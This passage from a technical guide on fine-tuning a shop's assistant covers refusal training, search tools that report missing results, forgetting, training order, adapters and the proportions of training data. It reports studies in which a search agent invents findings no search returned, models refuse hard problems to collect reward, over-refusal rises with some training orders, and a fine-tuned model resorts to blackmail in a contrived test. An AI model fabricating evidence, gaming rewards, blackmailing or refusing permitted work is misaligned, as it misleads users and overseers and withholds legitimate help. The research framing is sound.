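Most published training examples come with passages already chosen, so the model can only answer or refuse. The shop's assistant can also search again. If a search for "kettle BPA" finds nothing, a second search for "kettle lid material" might find that the lid is polypropylene. A model trained to refuse whenever the current passages are insufficient would refuse after the first search. One trained mainly on successful searches might keep searching even when the manuals don't cover the lid.

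*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that tool-using agents rarely stop querying a source after judging it useless. An ordinary search tool makes stopping harder because it returns its best matches even when none is relevant.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, changed the tool instead of the model. They used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and ran each question with and without the passages that answered it. When the answer was missing, the tool could return a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. A stronger version also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". The table shows how often each agent abstained on 257 of the questions when the answer was missing, in per cent:

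| Agent | Ordinary results | Ordinary results, with a system prompt requiring evidence | Tool explains that it found nothing | Tool also suggests what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 90.7 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 | 33.5 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 24.9 | 34.2 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 21.4 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
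| Search-R1 | 0 | Not tested | 0.8 | 5.1 |

The message had a large effect on the two Qwen models without training. A warning above the ordinary results hardly helped, apparently because the agents still relied on the passages they could see. With ordinary results, 65% of the wrong answers copied text from an irrelevant passage. An assistant that cites its sources could attach a real citation to such an answer, which would then pass a test that checks only whether citations exist.

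Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. When the tool returned a message that nothing was found, Opus answered 46.3% of these questions correctly and another 46.3% incorrectly. The questions were about Wikipedia facts, some of which a strong model can recall. It is much less likely to recall one shop's returns policy, but could still give a typical 30-day period. For these two models, an instruction in the system prompt reduced unsupported answers more than the tool's message did, but most remained with either.

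Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to search, responded to the message by searching more and then inventing results. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. Its training rewarded only answers that matched the reference, so a guess with probability $q$ of being right earned $q$ on average, while "unknown" earned nothing. Guessing was therefore never the worse choice. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes this reward scheme as the usual one for training search agents, and proposes making abstention an explicit final action.

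The wording also affected how often agents searched. On the other 300 questions, which required combining facts, Qwen3-8B averaged 4.1 searches after the plain explanation and 1.7 when the message also suggested answering "unknown". None of these searches could succeed, because the experimenters had removed the answers. In a shop where a better query might succeed, the same wording could make the assistant stop too soon.

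In these experiments the tool had correct information about whether the answer was missing, which a real tool would have to estimate. A simple detector based on search scores, set to interrupt about 5% of answerable questions, caught only 16% of the unanswerable ones in the Qwen3-8B test on the set of 257. A language model that judged each passage caught 61%, but also interrupted 28% of answerable questions. If 5% of the shop's questions had no answer in its documents, that judge would interrupt about nine answerable questions for every unanswerable one. The harm to accuracy on answerable questions varied, with Qwen3-8B losing only about a point in that test and Qwen3-32B falling from 32% to 24% on the multi-fact questions.

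The shop can combine a search tool that reports its results accurately with training examples that cover whole search sequences. Some examples should show a failed search, a better query and a cited answer. Others should show two or three sensible queries that all fail, followed by a refusal that mentions what the assistant looked for. A third group should stop at the first adequate passage. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) suggests a useful way to build training pairs, with the same question shown just before and just after the evidence becomes sufficient. In the "before" example, the correct response should be another search while reasonable queries remain, and a refusal only once they have run out.

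Testing also has to cover the steps that lead to a reply, because a refusal after one poor query is incorrect but can have the same wording as a correct refusal after a thorough search. For each question, the shop should record whether its documents contain the answer, how many searches the assistant made, and whether its citations support the reply.

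## Protecting earlier abilities with general data, training order and adapters

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. After the shop's assistant learns to cite policies and decline unanswerable questions, it might write worse summaries or ignore formatting instructions, even though none of the training examples involved either task. Developers can limit forgetting by mixing in general data, choosing the order in which they teach behaviours, or putting a behaviour in a separate adapter.

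### How replay works

Replay means mixing earlier or general data into new training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and add a term to the loss that resists it:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}},
$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The replay term can be ordinary SFT on the earlier data. It can also be a penalty on changes to the model's next-token probabilities, like the one López-Ávila and colleagues applied to harmless requests.

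In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models of about 4 billion parameters without replay on 9,600 short questions and answers about technical documents or recent biomedical articles. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require a written answer. They fell by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which was scored by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each option.

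The models' median response to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, probably because the training answers averaged about 30 tokens. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence. The shop runs a similar risk, since most capability refusals are only a sentence or two long. Its regression set should include requests for long answers, because a multiple-choice test could miss this kind of damage.

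For replay, Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions once. During training, they penalised changes to its probabilities on those answers. The average decline over all five tests fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned about as many new facts as they did without replay.

Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that small models already trained on a great deal of text could not learn much without forgetting something. They also found that a lower learning rate (smaller training steps) reduced forgetting but required more steps, while replay allowed larger steps with little forgetting.

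### General data protects the behaviours it exercises

The replay penalty acts directly only on the contexts in the replay data. If training changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the penalty is approximately

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta ,
$$

where $H$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs on the replayed text are to each weight. A change that leaves those outputs alone costs nothing, even if it destroys an ability that the replay data never used.

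Shi and colleagues tested this by applying the same penalty to different text. The figures are averages over three models and two subjects, in percentage points:

| Text to which the penalty applies | Change in instruction following | Average decline on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 |
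| The original model's answers to general instructions | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The comparison in the second row is partly unfair, because the factual answers contained about a tenth as many tokens as the replay data. The unprompted text had as many tokens as the answers to instructions, but it was not in the chat format, and it protected the models less well.

The replay instructions covered instruction following, academic tasks, maths, code and translation, and the tests covered similar abilities. Shi and colleagues didn't test abilities missing from the replay data, and they give safety behaviour as an example of such an ability. Their result therefore doesn't show that general chat data would preserve the shop's safety refusals or tool calls.

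Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, provide more direct evidence about tools. They studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. It had almost stopped calling tools. They then trained it further on examples in which a model searches a library of theorems and uses the results in a proof. These are its BFCL scores, in per cent:

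| Model | Accuracy on author-written calls | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| After the maths training | 4.6 | 95.8 |
| After 100 search examples | 83.8 | 21.7 |
| After 1,000 search examples | 83.5 | 36.3 |
| After 18,000 search examples | 80.2 | 49.2 |

The 95.8% is another case of a model scoring well on irrelevance because it rarely calls any tool. Training on 100 examples about theorems restored most of its ability to call unrelated tools, such as weather services, which suggests that the maths training had suppressed that ability rather than erased it. But every example contained a search, and after this training the model called tools that didn't fit. Chung and colleagues conclude that it also needs examples where the right response is to call no tool. The improvement with more examples may partly reflect less repetition, since they trained for 128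 passes over the set of 100 examples and one pass over the set of 18,000.

They also tried averaging the weights of the maths model with those of Qwen3-32B. Theorem proving declined as tool use returned, and no average preserved both.

The shop's general data should therefore include tool calls, requests that no tool fits, questions the model should answer directly, long written answers and safety refusals.

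### Who writes the general responses

Public instruction datasets come with responses, often written by another model. A developer can train on these responses unchanged, or keep only the prompts and have the model being fine-tuned write its own responses before training.

Shi and colleagues compared training on the dataset's responses with training on the model's own, using the same prompts and ordinary SFT. The average decline was 7.5 points with the dataset's responses and 3.1 with the model's own. Replacing SFT with the penalty on probabilities lowered the decline only slightly further, to 2.4, so the source of the responses mattered more than the form of the loss. With the dataset's responses, one model lost 18 points on MMLU in one subject and 12 in the other.

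This can happen even when the other writer is as good or better. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers model training, describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B. Training the model on its own responses preserved its chat abilities better than training it on responses from the larger Qwen3-32B. Another model's responses differ in style and content, so training on them teaches the model something new when the aim is to keep it the same.

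Developers who don't have a model's original training data can still replay text from another source if they use the penalty on probabilities. Marek and colleagues trained a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They didn't have Llama's training data, so they used text from another model's training data instead. Ordinary next-token training on this text caused more forgetting than no replay. Adding the penalty almost eliminated forgetting, because it keeps the model's predictions from changing much without teaching the model to reproduce the text.

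Regenerated responses also preserve the model's faults. If the shop's assistant already refuses some harmless questions, its regenerated answers will include those refusals, so the shop should check the answers before training on them, as López-Ávila and colleagues did. Regeneration is unsuitable for the targeted examples, which are needed because the model doesn't yet respond to those prompts correctly.

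Even SFT on a model's own answers causes some forgetting. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own responses to chat prompts, and instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. If $p_0$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token and $z$ is the sampled token, the gradient at the output is $p_0 - e_z$, where $e_z$ is 1 for $z$ and 0 for all other tokens. The gradient averages to zero over many samples, but each batch still moves the weights a little. After a few batches, the saved responses no longer quite match what the model would write. The penalty on full probabilities has no gradient at the start, so it avoids this source of drift.

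### Restoring behaviour with an earlier version of the model

In self-distillation, a model learns from another version of itself. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the term to learning from an earlier version or from the same model given a different input. InstructReplay is one example, because the original model supplies both the responses and the target probabilities before training begins.

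On-policy distillation differs in that the model being trained writes new responses throughout. A teacher model scores each token by how likely it would have been to write it. The quantity to reduce is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right],
$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response. Because the average is over text the model now writes, training corrects the mistakes it currently makes. Saved responses may never contain those mistakes.

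Thinking Machines used this to repair a company assistant. It first trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, with and without chat responses that Qwen3-8B had written. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts:

| Training | Company questions answered correctly | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
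| The same mix, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mix of documents and chat data fully preserved the original instruction-following score. Distillation recovered most of the remaining drop in that score without losing the new knowledge.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar difference in a programming task. On-policy self-distillation gave the best balance of learning and forgetting. SFT on successful responses from the same initial teacher learned less and forgot more.

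The shop could use the method after teaching its assistant new refusals, but the earlier model, which acts as the teacher, was not trained on them. If the distillation prompts included "Change the delivery address on order 48213", the teacher might favour a needless lookup or a false promise, and training would undo the refusal. The shop should leave such requests out of this stage and rerun all its refusal tests afterwards, because changes to the shared weights could still weaken the refusals.

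### Why deleting examples may not remove a behaviour

Google DeepMind's informal research update *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes cases where deleting the training examples that showed an unwanted behaviour had almost no effect on that behaviour in the fine-tuned model.

The company's interpretability team trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo, an open model. One version used responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other used Olmo's original training responses, which came from two other models. The team then tested whether each version doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising recent documents, and whether it resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both unwanted traits appeared only in the version trained on Gemini's responses.

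The team next looked for the prompts that mattered. For the confusion about dates, they chose 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose 540 where either response involved role-play. They left Gemini's responses in place on all the other prompts and tried two changes to the chosen ones:

| Change to the chosen prompts | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|
| Delete the prompts and their responses | Almost none |
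| Keep the prompts but use the original Olmo responses | The trait disappeared |

The reverse also held. When the chosen prompts had Gemini's responses and all the others had the original ones, the trait appeared.

One explanation is that the remaining responses contain milder forms of the trait, which the model generalises to the prompts whose responses were deleted. Another is that the model infers a general character from all its examples, and deleting a few doesn't change it. The team could not tell which explanation was right. In either case, a replacement response shows the model what to do on those prompts, while deletion leaves it to generalise from the rest.

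A third trait, expressing distress after the model was repeatedly told it was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on who wrote the responses. None of the experiments was about excessive refusals, and the blackmail results were noisy. Filtering can also work, and in EffectWorld a repair that included deleting stock refusals restored most of the lost tool calls. However, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a broader test with a conclusion similar to that of the earlier experiments. The researchers scored each of 25,000 examples for its likely contribution to several behaviours, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model.

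If the shop finds logs in which the assistant falsely promises to change an address, it should therefore keep the request and replace the promise with a correct refusal. It should also check for unwanted habits in the model that writes its synthetic examples. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the trained model's scores on the first two traits broadly followed those of the model that wrote the responses it was trained on.

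### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

The responsible examples are hard to find when nobody knows what they have in common. The interpretability company Goodfire has developed ways to search for them using a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, its researchers represented a change in behaviour and each training example as lists of activations, then looked for examples whose lists pointed in the same direction as the list for the change. They checked the matches by editing the data and retraining the model.

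They applied this to OLMo 2, which responded to more harmful requests after preference optimisation, but only when the prompt also contained distracting material. Ordinary tests of harmful requests would have missed the change.

Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* extends the work by predicting such changes before a full training run. Ai2, the research institute that develops Olmo, described it in September 2026. Preference optimisation on Ai2's public dataset, Dolci, had improved Olmo 3's general abilities but made it more willing to answer harmful requests, for example when they were part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the increased willingness to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged the model to comply and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire reports that training on the corrected data improved safety and general performance.

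The method also revealed that preference optimisation had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas, a change that few people would have thought to test for.

Goodfire's corrections may have worked better than Google DeepMind's deletions because Goodfire was working with preference pairs, which a developer can reverse as well as remove. Goodfire also needed the individual pairs, intermediate versions of the model and the full training recipe, all of which Ai2 had published. The shop would have its own data and recipe, but if it starts from a model whose earlier training data is secret, it can trace only the behaviours that its own fine-tuning caused.

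A simple version needs no special tools. If the assistant starts refusing lookups that mention refunds, the shop can collect the training examples it suspects, correct them and retrain. If the refusals stop, and correcting the same number of random examples doesn't stop them, the suspected examples were probably the cause.

### One mixed run or several stages

A developer can shuffle all the examples together or teach one behaviour after another. Shuffling lets the examples of each behaviour counteract the side effects of training on the others throughout the run. If the developer trains in separate stages instead, nothing protects the first behaviour during the second stage unless some of the first stage's data is replayed.

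Son and colleagues compared both approaches in September 2026. They used one dataset to teach three models to decline questions they couldn't answer from their own knowledge, and another for safety refusals. The safety dataset also aimed to prevent refusals of harmless requests. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

| Training | MMLU | School maths | Trivia answered correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
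|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge refusals only | 65.5 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 31.4 | 59.6 |
| Safety only | 57.4 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 95.4 | 74.8 |
| One mixed run | 55.4 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 70.8 | 16.0 |

Teaching safety first and knowledge refusals second damaged general ability and made the model refuse three-quarters of the harmless look-alikes. This model also refused more harmful requests than the others, as expected from one that refuses so much. Teaching safety second largely preserved general ability. The mixed run refused about as accurately as that order but was worse at maths and trivia. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 showed the same broad pattern, with MMLU scores about 9 points higher when safety training came last rather than first.

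Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses responses, and that knowledge training then can't make the refusals more selective. Order may also matter partly because it helps to end with the dataset that corrects over-refusal. Training on knowledge refusals alone raised refusals of harmless look-alikes to 59.6%, while the safety dataset lowered them to 12.4%. This can't explain the whole effect, because safety training followed by knowledge training did worse on MMLU, maths and harmless requests than training on either dataset alone.

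Their analysis of the models' activations gives another reason to expect interference. A classifier trained to recognise prompts that call for a safety refusal was 81% to 86% accurate when tested on knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals and tested on safety refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal share some internal signals, so training one can affect the other, but this doesn't establish which training order is best.

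The mixed run combined only the two refusal datasets, and general data might have improved it. The experiment also didn't include tools or retrieved documents. The shop could train on evidence refusals first, then on safety refusals with their harmless counterparts. The second stage should also replay some of the evidence refusals. The shop could then compare the result with a single mixed run, using the same general data in both.

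Some developers of large models train separate specialist models and then combine them. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra went through SFT and then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. This approach lets developers tune each specialist separately, but it costs far more than a training run on mixed data.

### What each stage added in Scale's Nemotron training

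A developer who trains in stages can measure what improves and what gets worse at each stage. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 2026) gives an example. Scale sells training data and used its own safety dataset for the work, so it has a commercial interest in a good result.

The company trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an NVIDIA model, and tested it on FORTRESS, a benchmark that Scale also built. FORTRESS has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes, and lower scores are better on both. SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts came first. Scale then continued with synthetic reasoning examples and DPO. These results are for the model with its reasoning mode on:

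| Stage | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| After SFT | 20.8 | No increase |
| After the later stages | 15.3 | 12.5 |

SFT achieved nearly half of the total reduction in risk without adding refusals. The later stages reduced risk by another 5.5 points but raised the over-refusal score by 4.5. A developer whose users rarely send dangerous requests might reasonably stop after SFT. Scale doesn't report separate results for the synthetic examples and DPO, so readers can't tell which caused the extra refusals.

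The model's accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not drop. This is limited evidence about its other abilities, and the test does not measure whether the model still calls tools correctly.

Scale trained another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, by reinforcement learning to decline requests to profile people, such as guessing which job candidates are foreign-born. Each of the 260 test requests had a lawful version without the profiling. Training raised the share of profiling requests that Bolt declined from 8% to 59%, and Bolt completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both before and after. This is a good result for training on a model's own responses, but Scale did not compare it with SFT on the same task. After training, Bolt also refused slightly more harmless requests on another benchmark.

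### Separate adapters for answerability and citation

A LoRA adapter that stays on for every request does not reliably protect earlier abilities. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on code. Shi and colleagues also found less forgetting, with an average decline of 13.7 points compared with 28.1 for full fine-tuning, but their LoRA models learned a third as much. In Marek and colleagues' test of a small model, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

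An adapter protects earlier abilities better if the developer switches it on for only one step. IBM has released a set of such adapters for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes five, including one that judges whether a question is answerable and one that adds citations.

The answerability adapter reads the conversation and retrieved passages, then outputs "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the question is answerable, the original model writes the reply with the adapter off. If not, the surrounding program gives a fixed refusal. The original model's weights never change, so its replies are the same as they would be without the adapter.

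Danilevsky and colleagues tested this on conversations with five retrieved passages per question. With the adapter, the system declined 37% of unanswerable questions, up from 8%, but answered 88% of answerable ones, down from 97%. If both errors are equally bad, the adapter is worth using only when more than about 24% of questions are unanswerable. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, that threshold falls to about 7%.

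The adapter did much better on another test that included supporting documents, identifying 89% of unanswerable questions. The shop should therefore test such an adapter with its own search results.

Danilevsky and colleagues combined correct refusals and faithful answers in one score, which was 50 for the original system. Adding either the answerability adapter or an adapter that rewrites the user's question before searching raised the score to 57, and adding both raised it to 61.

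The citation adapter matches each sentence of a finished reply to supporting sentences in the documents, so it can add citations to another model's answers without changing their wording. On one benchmark, it scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B citing their own answers. On four sets of longer documents, it scored 13 to 36 points higher than Llama. However, Llama had only a prompt with an example, and a larger model fine-tuned for citation might have done better. Adding citations afterwards can't correct an unsupported claim, although the adapter's failure to find a source for a sentence could be a useful warning.

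### What routing between adapters costs

Each adapter adds a step before or after the reply. A model normally stores intermediate results for the conversation so far in a key-value cache to avoid processing the same text again. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes those results, so the model has to process the whole conversation again for each adapter.

IBM's *Activated LoRA* (2025) reduces this cost by applying the adapter's weights only after the point where the program calls it. The adapter can then reuse the original model's cache. Suppose $N$ adapters read the same $T$ tokens and each writes $n$ new ones. The cost of comparing tokens with one another grows as

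$$
N(T+n)^2 \;\text{ for ordinary adapters, and }\; N\,T\,n \;\text{ for activated ones.}
$$

For a 4,000-token conversation and a 20-token verdict, the first figure is about 200 times the second, ignoring constant factors. Each ordinary adapter must also store results for all 4,020 tokens, while an activated one stores only its own 20.

The serving software has to support this reuse. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, keeps each adapter's cache separate by default. The paper's modified version of vLLM lets the original model and activated adapters share the conversation's cache in both directions.

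Adapters can also contradict one another. Danilevsky and colleagues ask how a developer should interpret the results when one adapter classifies a question as unanswerable but another finds plenty of citations for the answer. They warn that every added adapter makes the system harder to test. Wrongly classifying a question as unanswerable early on is especially harmful, because the program then refuses before the original model has tried to answer.

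Separate adapters suit decisions that the shop can make before or after the main reply, and they are easy to replace when the documents or search tool change. They also let the shop train each behaviour by a different method, such as SFT for evidence refusals and preference pairs for citation. Mixing the data is better when the refusal is part of a longer response, because a single verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" doesn't fit a message that needs both a lookup and a refusal. Danilevsky and colleagues did not compare their adapters with one model trained on all the same data, so the shop would have to test this itself.

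## Setting the proportions of the mix

Once the examples are ready, the developer has to decide how much of each source to use. Refusals can make up 5% of a mix by one measure and less than 1% by another, so the developer first needs to choose which measure to use.

### Examples, tokens and repetitions

If the shop has 602 annotated refusals, as many as Shopify collected, and 40,000 logged answers, refusals make up 1.5% of the 40,602 examples. If a refusal averages 30 tokens and an answer 200, refusals make up only 0.2% of the trained tokens, or 18,060 of about 8 million.

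A sampling weight of $w$ makes the trainer draw each refusal $w$ times as often as each answer. With $N_R$ refusals and $N_A$ answers, the weight that brings refusals to a share $s$ of the examples drawn is

$$
w = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{N_A}{N_R}.
$$

For a 5% share, $w$ is about 3.5. At that weight, refusals would still be 0.8% of the tokens, and raising that to 5% would take a weight of about 23.

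Weights also increase repetition. At a weight of 3.5, the model trains on each refusal about 10 times in three epochs (passes through the data). At a weight of 23, it trains on each one about 70 times, and may memorise the 602 requests instead of learning what they have in common. Adding an epoch increases repetition without changing either share. OpenAI suggests one or two more epochs if a model doesn't follow its training data closely enough, mainly for tasks with a single ideal response.

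The share of examples usually affects the choice between refusing and answering more than the share of tokens does. A model mostly makes that choice in its first few tokens, and every response has one opening, however long it is. If the trainer averages the loss over all the tokens in a large batch, each opening counts equally, so refusals have 1.5% of the influence on that choice.

Some trainers average the loss within each example first. The opening of a 30-token refusal then has a weight of 1/30, and the opening of a 200-token answer has a weight of 1/200. The refusals' share of the total weight on openings becomes

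$$
\frac{602/30}{602/30 + 40{,}000/200} \approx 9\%.
$$

Training on the same file can produce quite different refusal rates depending on how the trainer averages the loss. The developer should check which method it uses, and check again after changing the batch size, because the two methods give the same result when a batch holds one example but can differ when it holds more.

The share of tokens matters more for the content of responses. A tool call might take 20 tokens, so long logged answers can dominate training even when half the examples contain a call. The developer should also count the refusals in every source, since the general data may contain some. In EffectWorld, stock refusals appeared in less than 4% of the mix but were one likely cause of the lost tool calls.

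### Matching the refusal rate expected in use

OpenAI advises developers to compare the balance of responses in their training data with the balance they want in use. In its example, the assistant says it cannot answer in 60% of the training responses but should say so in only 5% of responses in use, so the fine-tuned model is likely to refuse too often.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that call for a refusal. For a particular request $x$, the odds that it calls for a refusal ($R$) rather than an answer ($A$) are

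$$
\frac{P(R\mid x)}{P(A\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid R)}{p(x\mid A)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.
$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common $x$ is among requests to refuse and among requests to answer. If that fraction is the same in training and in use, only $\pi$ differs. A model that fits its training data perfectly then multiplies the correct odds by

$$
k = \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_U/(1-\pi_U)},
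$$

where $\pi_T$ is the refusal share in training and $\pi_U$ the share in use. If refusals are 50% of training and 5% of use, $k$ is 19. A request with a 10% chance of deserving refusal has odds of 1 to 9, which become 19 to 9, or 68%. Other requests shift as follows:

| Correct chance that the request calls for a refusal | Chance after training on 50% refusals |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
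| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

A model that always gives its more probable response would refuse any request with more than a 5% chance of warranting refusal. Clear requests are fairly safe, so the errors would mostly affect doubtful ones. In OpenAI's example, $k$ is 28.5.

The 19-fold increase is better treated as a warning than as a forecast, because the calculation relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that requests within each class are distributed the same way in training and in use. The shop's data would deliberately break this assumption, since the harmless counterparts put many more answers near the boundary than real traffic does. This lowers the odds of refusal there and offsets part of the increase. The second assumption is that the model has fully adapted to the new data, but a short fine-tuning run may move it only part of the way.

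### When to train on more refusals than users will need

The proportion of refusals in the training data should match the proportion in use only if a wrong refusal and a wrong answer are equally bad. A model that picks its more probable response refuses when the correct odds of refusal exceed $1/k$. By the threshold derived earlier, it should refuse when they exceed $C_R/C_A$, where $C_R$ and $C_A$ measure how bad a wrong refusal and a wrong answer are. The developer should therefore multiply the odds in use by $k = C_A/C_R$ to get the training odds. If 5% of the shop's requests call for a refusal and a wrong answer is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the training odds should be $4 \times 1/19$, which makes refusals about 17% of the examples.

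If a separate classifier decides when to refuse, the developer can train it on any convenient share and then divide its odds by $k$. This correction is harder to apply to a model that writes its reply directly.

Matching is also impractical for rare refusals. If one request in 2,000 calls for a safety refusal, a matched set of 40,000 examples would contain 20 refusals, too few to cover many kinds of harm. The shop would need to include more and balance them with harmless counterparts.

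A developer has to set two proportions, the number of counterparts for each refusal and the share of the whole mix that refusals and counterparts take up together. Published safety recipes with equal numbers of refusals and counterparts usually describe only the first proportion. For example, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports reinforcement learning with as many prompts to comply with as prompts to refuse outright. A developer who used that ratio to set the share of refusals in the whole mix would be making the mistake OpenAI warns about.

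### Unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics, varying the share of unanswerable problems. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of about 40,000 training problems with the unanswerable ones. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct solution or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, and 0 otherwise.

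The table gives approximate percentages. Refusal rates are averages over three sets of unanswerable questions, and accuracy is an average over five sets of solvable maths problems.

| Model | Refusals, 1% unanswerable | Refusals, 10% | Refusals, 50% | Accuracy, 0% unanswerable | Accuracy, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Under 20 | 83 | 95 | 55 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20 | 91 | Over 80 | 50–53 | 50–53 |
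| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25 | 75 | 98 | 36 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15 | 13 | 95 | Up to 49 | 43 |

Shi, Zhao and Song recommend 10%, which worked for the three larger models. The smallest model learned almost nothing from 10% but refused about 90% of the time after training on 30%. At 10%, accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by no more than 5 points, but it fell by 7 to 10 points in the three Qwen models on problems from a 2023 US competition.

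The reward explains why hard problems suffer most. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and $q$ the chance that the model can solve it if it is answerable. "I don't know" earns $u$ on average, and an attempt earns $(1-u)q$, so refusing pays better when

$$
\frac{u}{1-u} > q .
$$

If 10% of training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it gets more reward on average by refusing whenever its chance of solving the problem, if answerable, is below 11%. If 30% are unanswerable, that threshold rises to 43%. A model can therefore increase its reward by refusing hard problems, even if it never learns to recognise a missing fact.

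Some of the measured refusals may be of this kind. One of the three tests consists of unanswerable factual questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of them after training on 10%. The evaluation had no matching set of answerable factual questions, so it can't rule out that the model became reluctant to answer factual questions in general. The training data also had faults. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 13% of o3-mini's edits had not produced a proper unanswerable problem.

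### How the starting model changes the effect of a share

The share in reinforcement learning does not work like the share in SFT, because a model can earn a reward only for responses it actually tries. If it refuses with probability $p$, the average change in its log-odds of refusing is proportional to

$$
p(1-p)(r_R - r_A),
$$

where $r_R$ and $r_A$ are the average rewards for refusing and answering. A model that refuses 0.1% of the time gets about one-ninetieth of the push that it would get at 10%, for the same difference in reward.

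This probably explains a striking result in *To Answer or to Abstain*, which compares the same shares under three kinds of training. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it to search Wikipedia. The table shows how often the trained model refused to answer test questions, in per cent:

| Training | No added data | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, with added refusals | 0 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
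| Reinforcement learning only, with added unanswerable questions | 0.5 | 6.0 | 29.3 | 52.2 |
| SFT on searches, then reinforcement learning with added unanswerable questions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

At 30%, one model refused more than half the questions and another refused almost none. The second model never refused after SFT on 5,000 search examples, so reinforcement learning had hardly any refusals to reward. Without that SFT stage, refusals rose quickly and accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should first check that the model sometimes refuses correctly, and if it doesn't, use SFT on a few examples of correct refusals.

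### Safety data: a few per cent, if the examples are good

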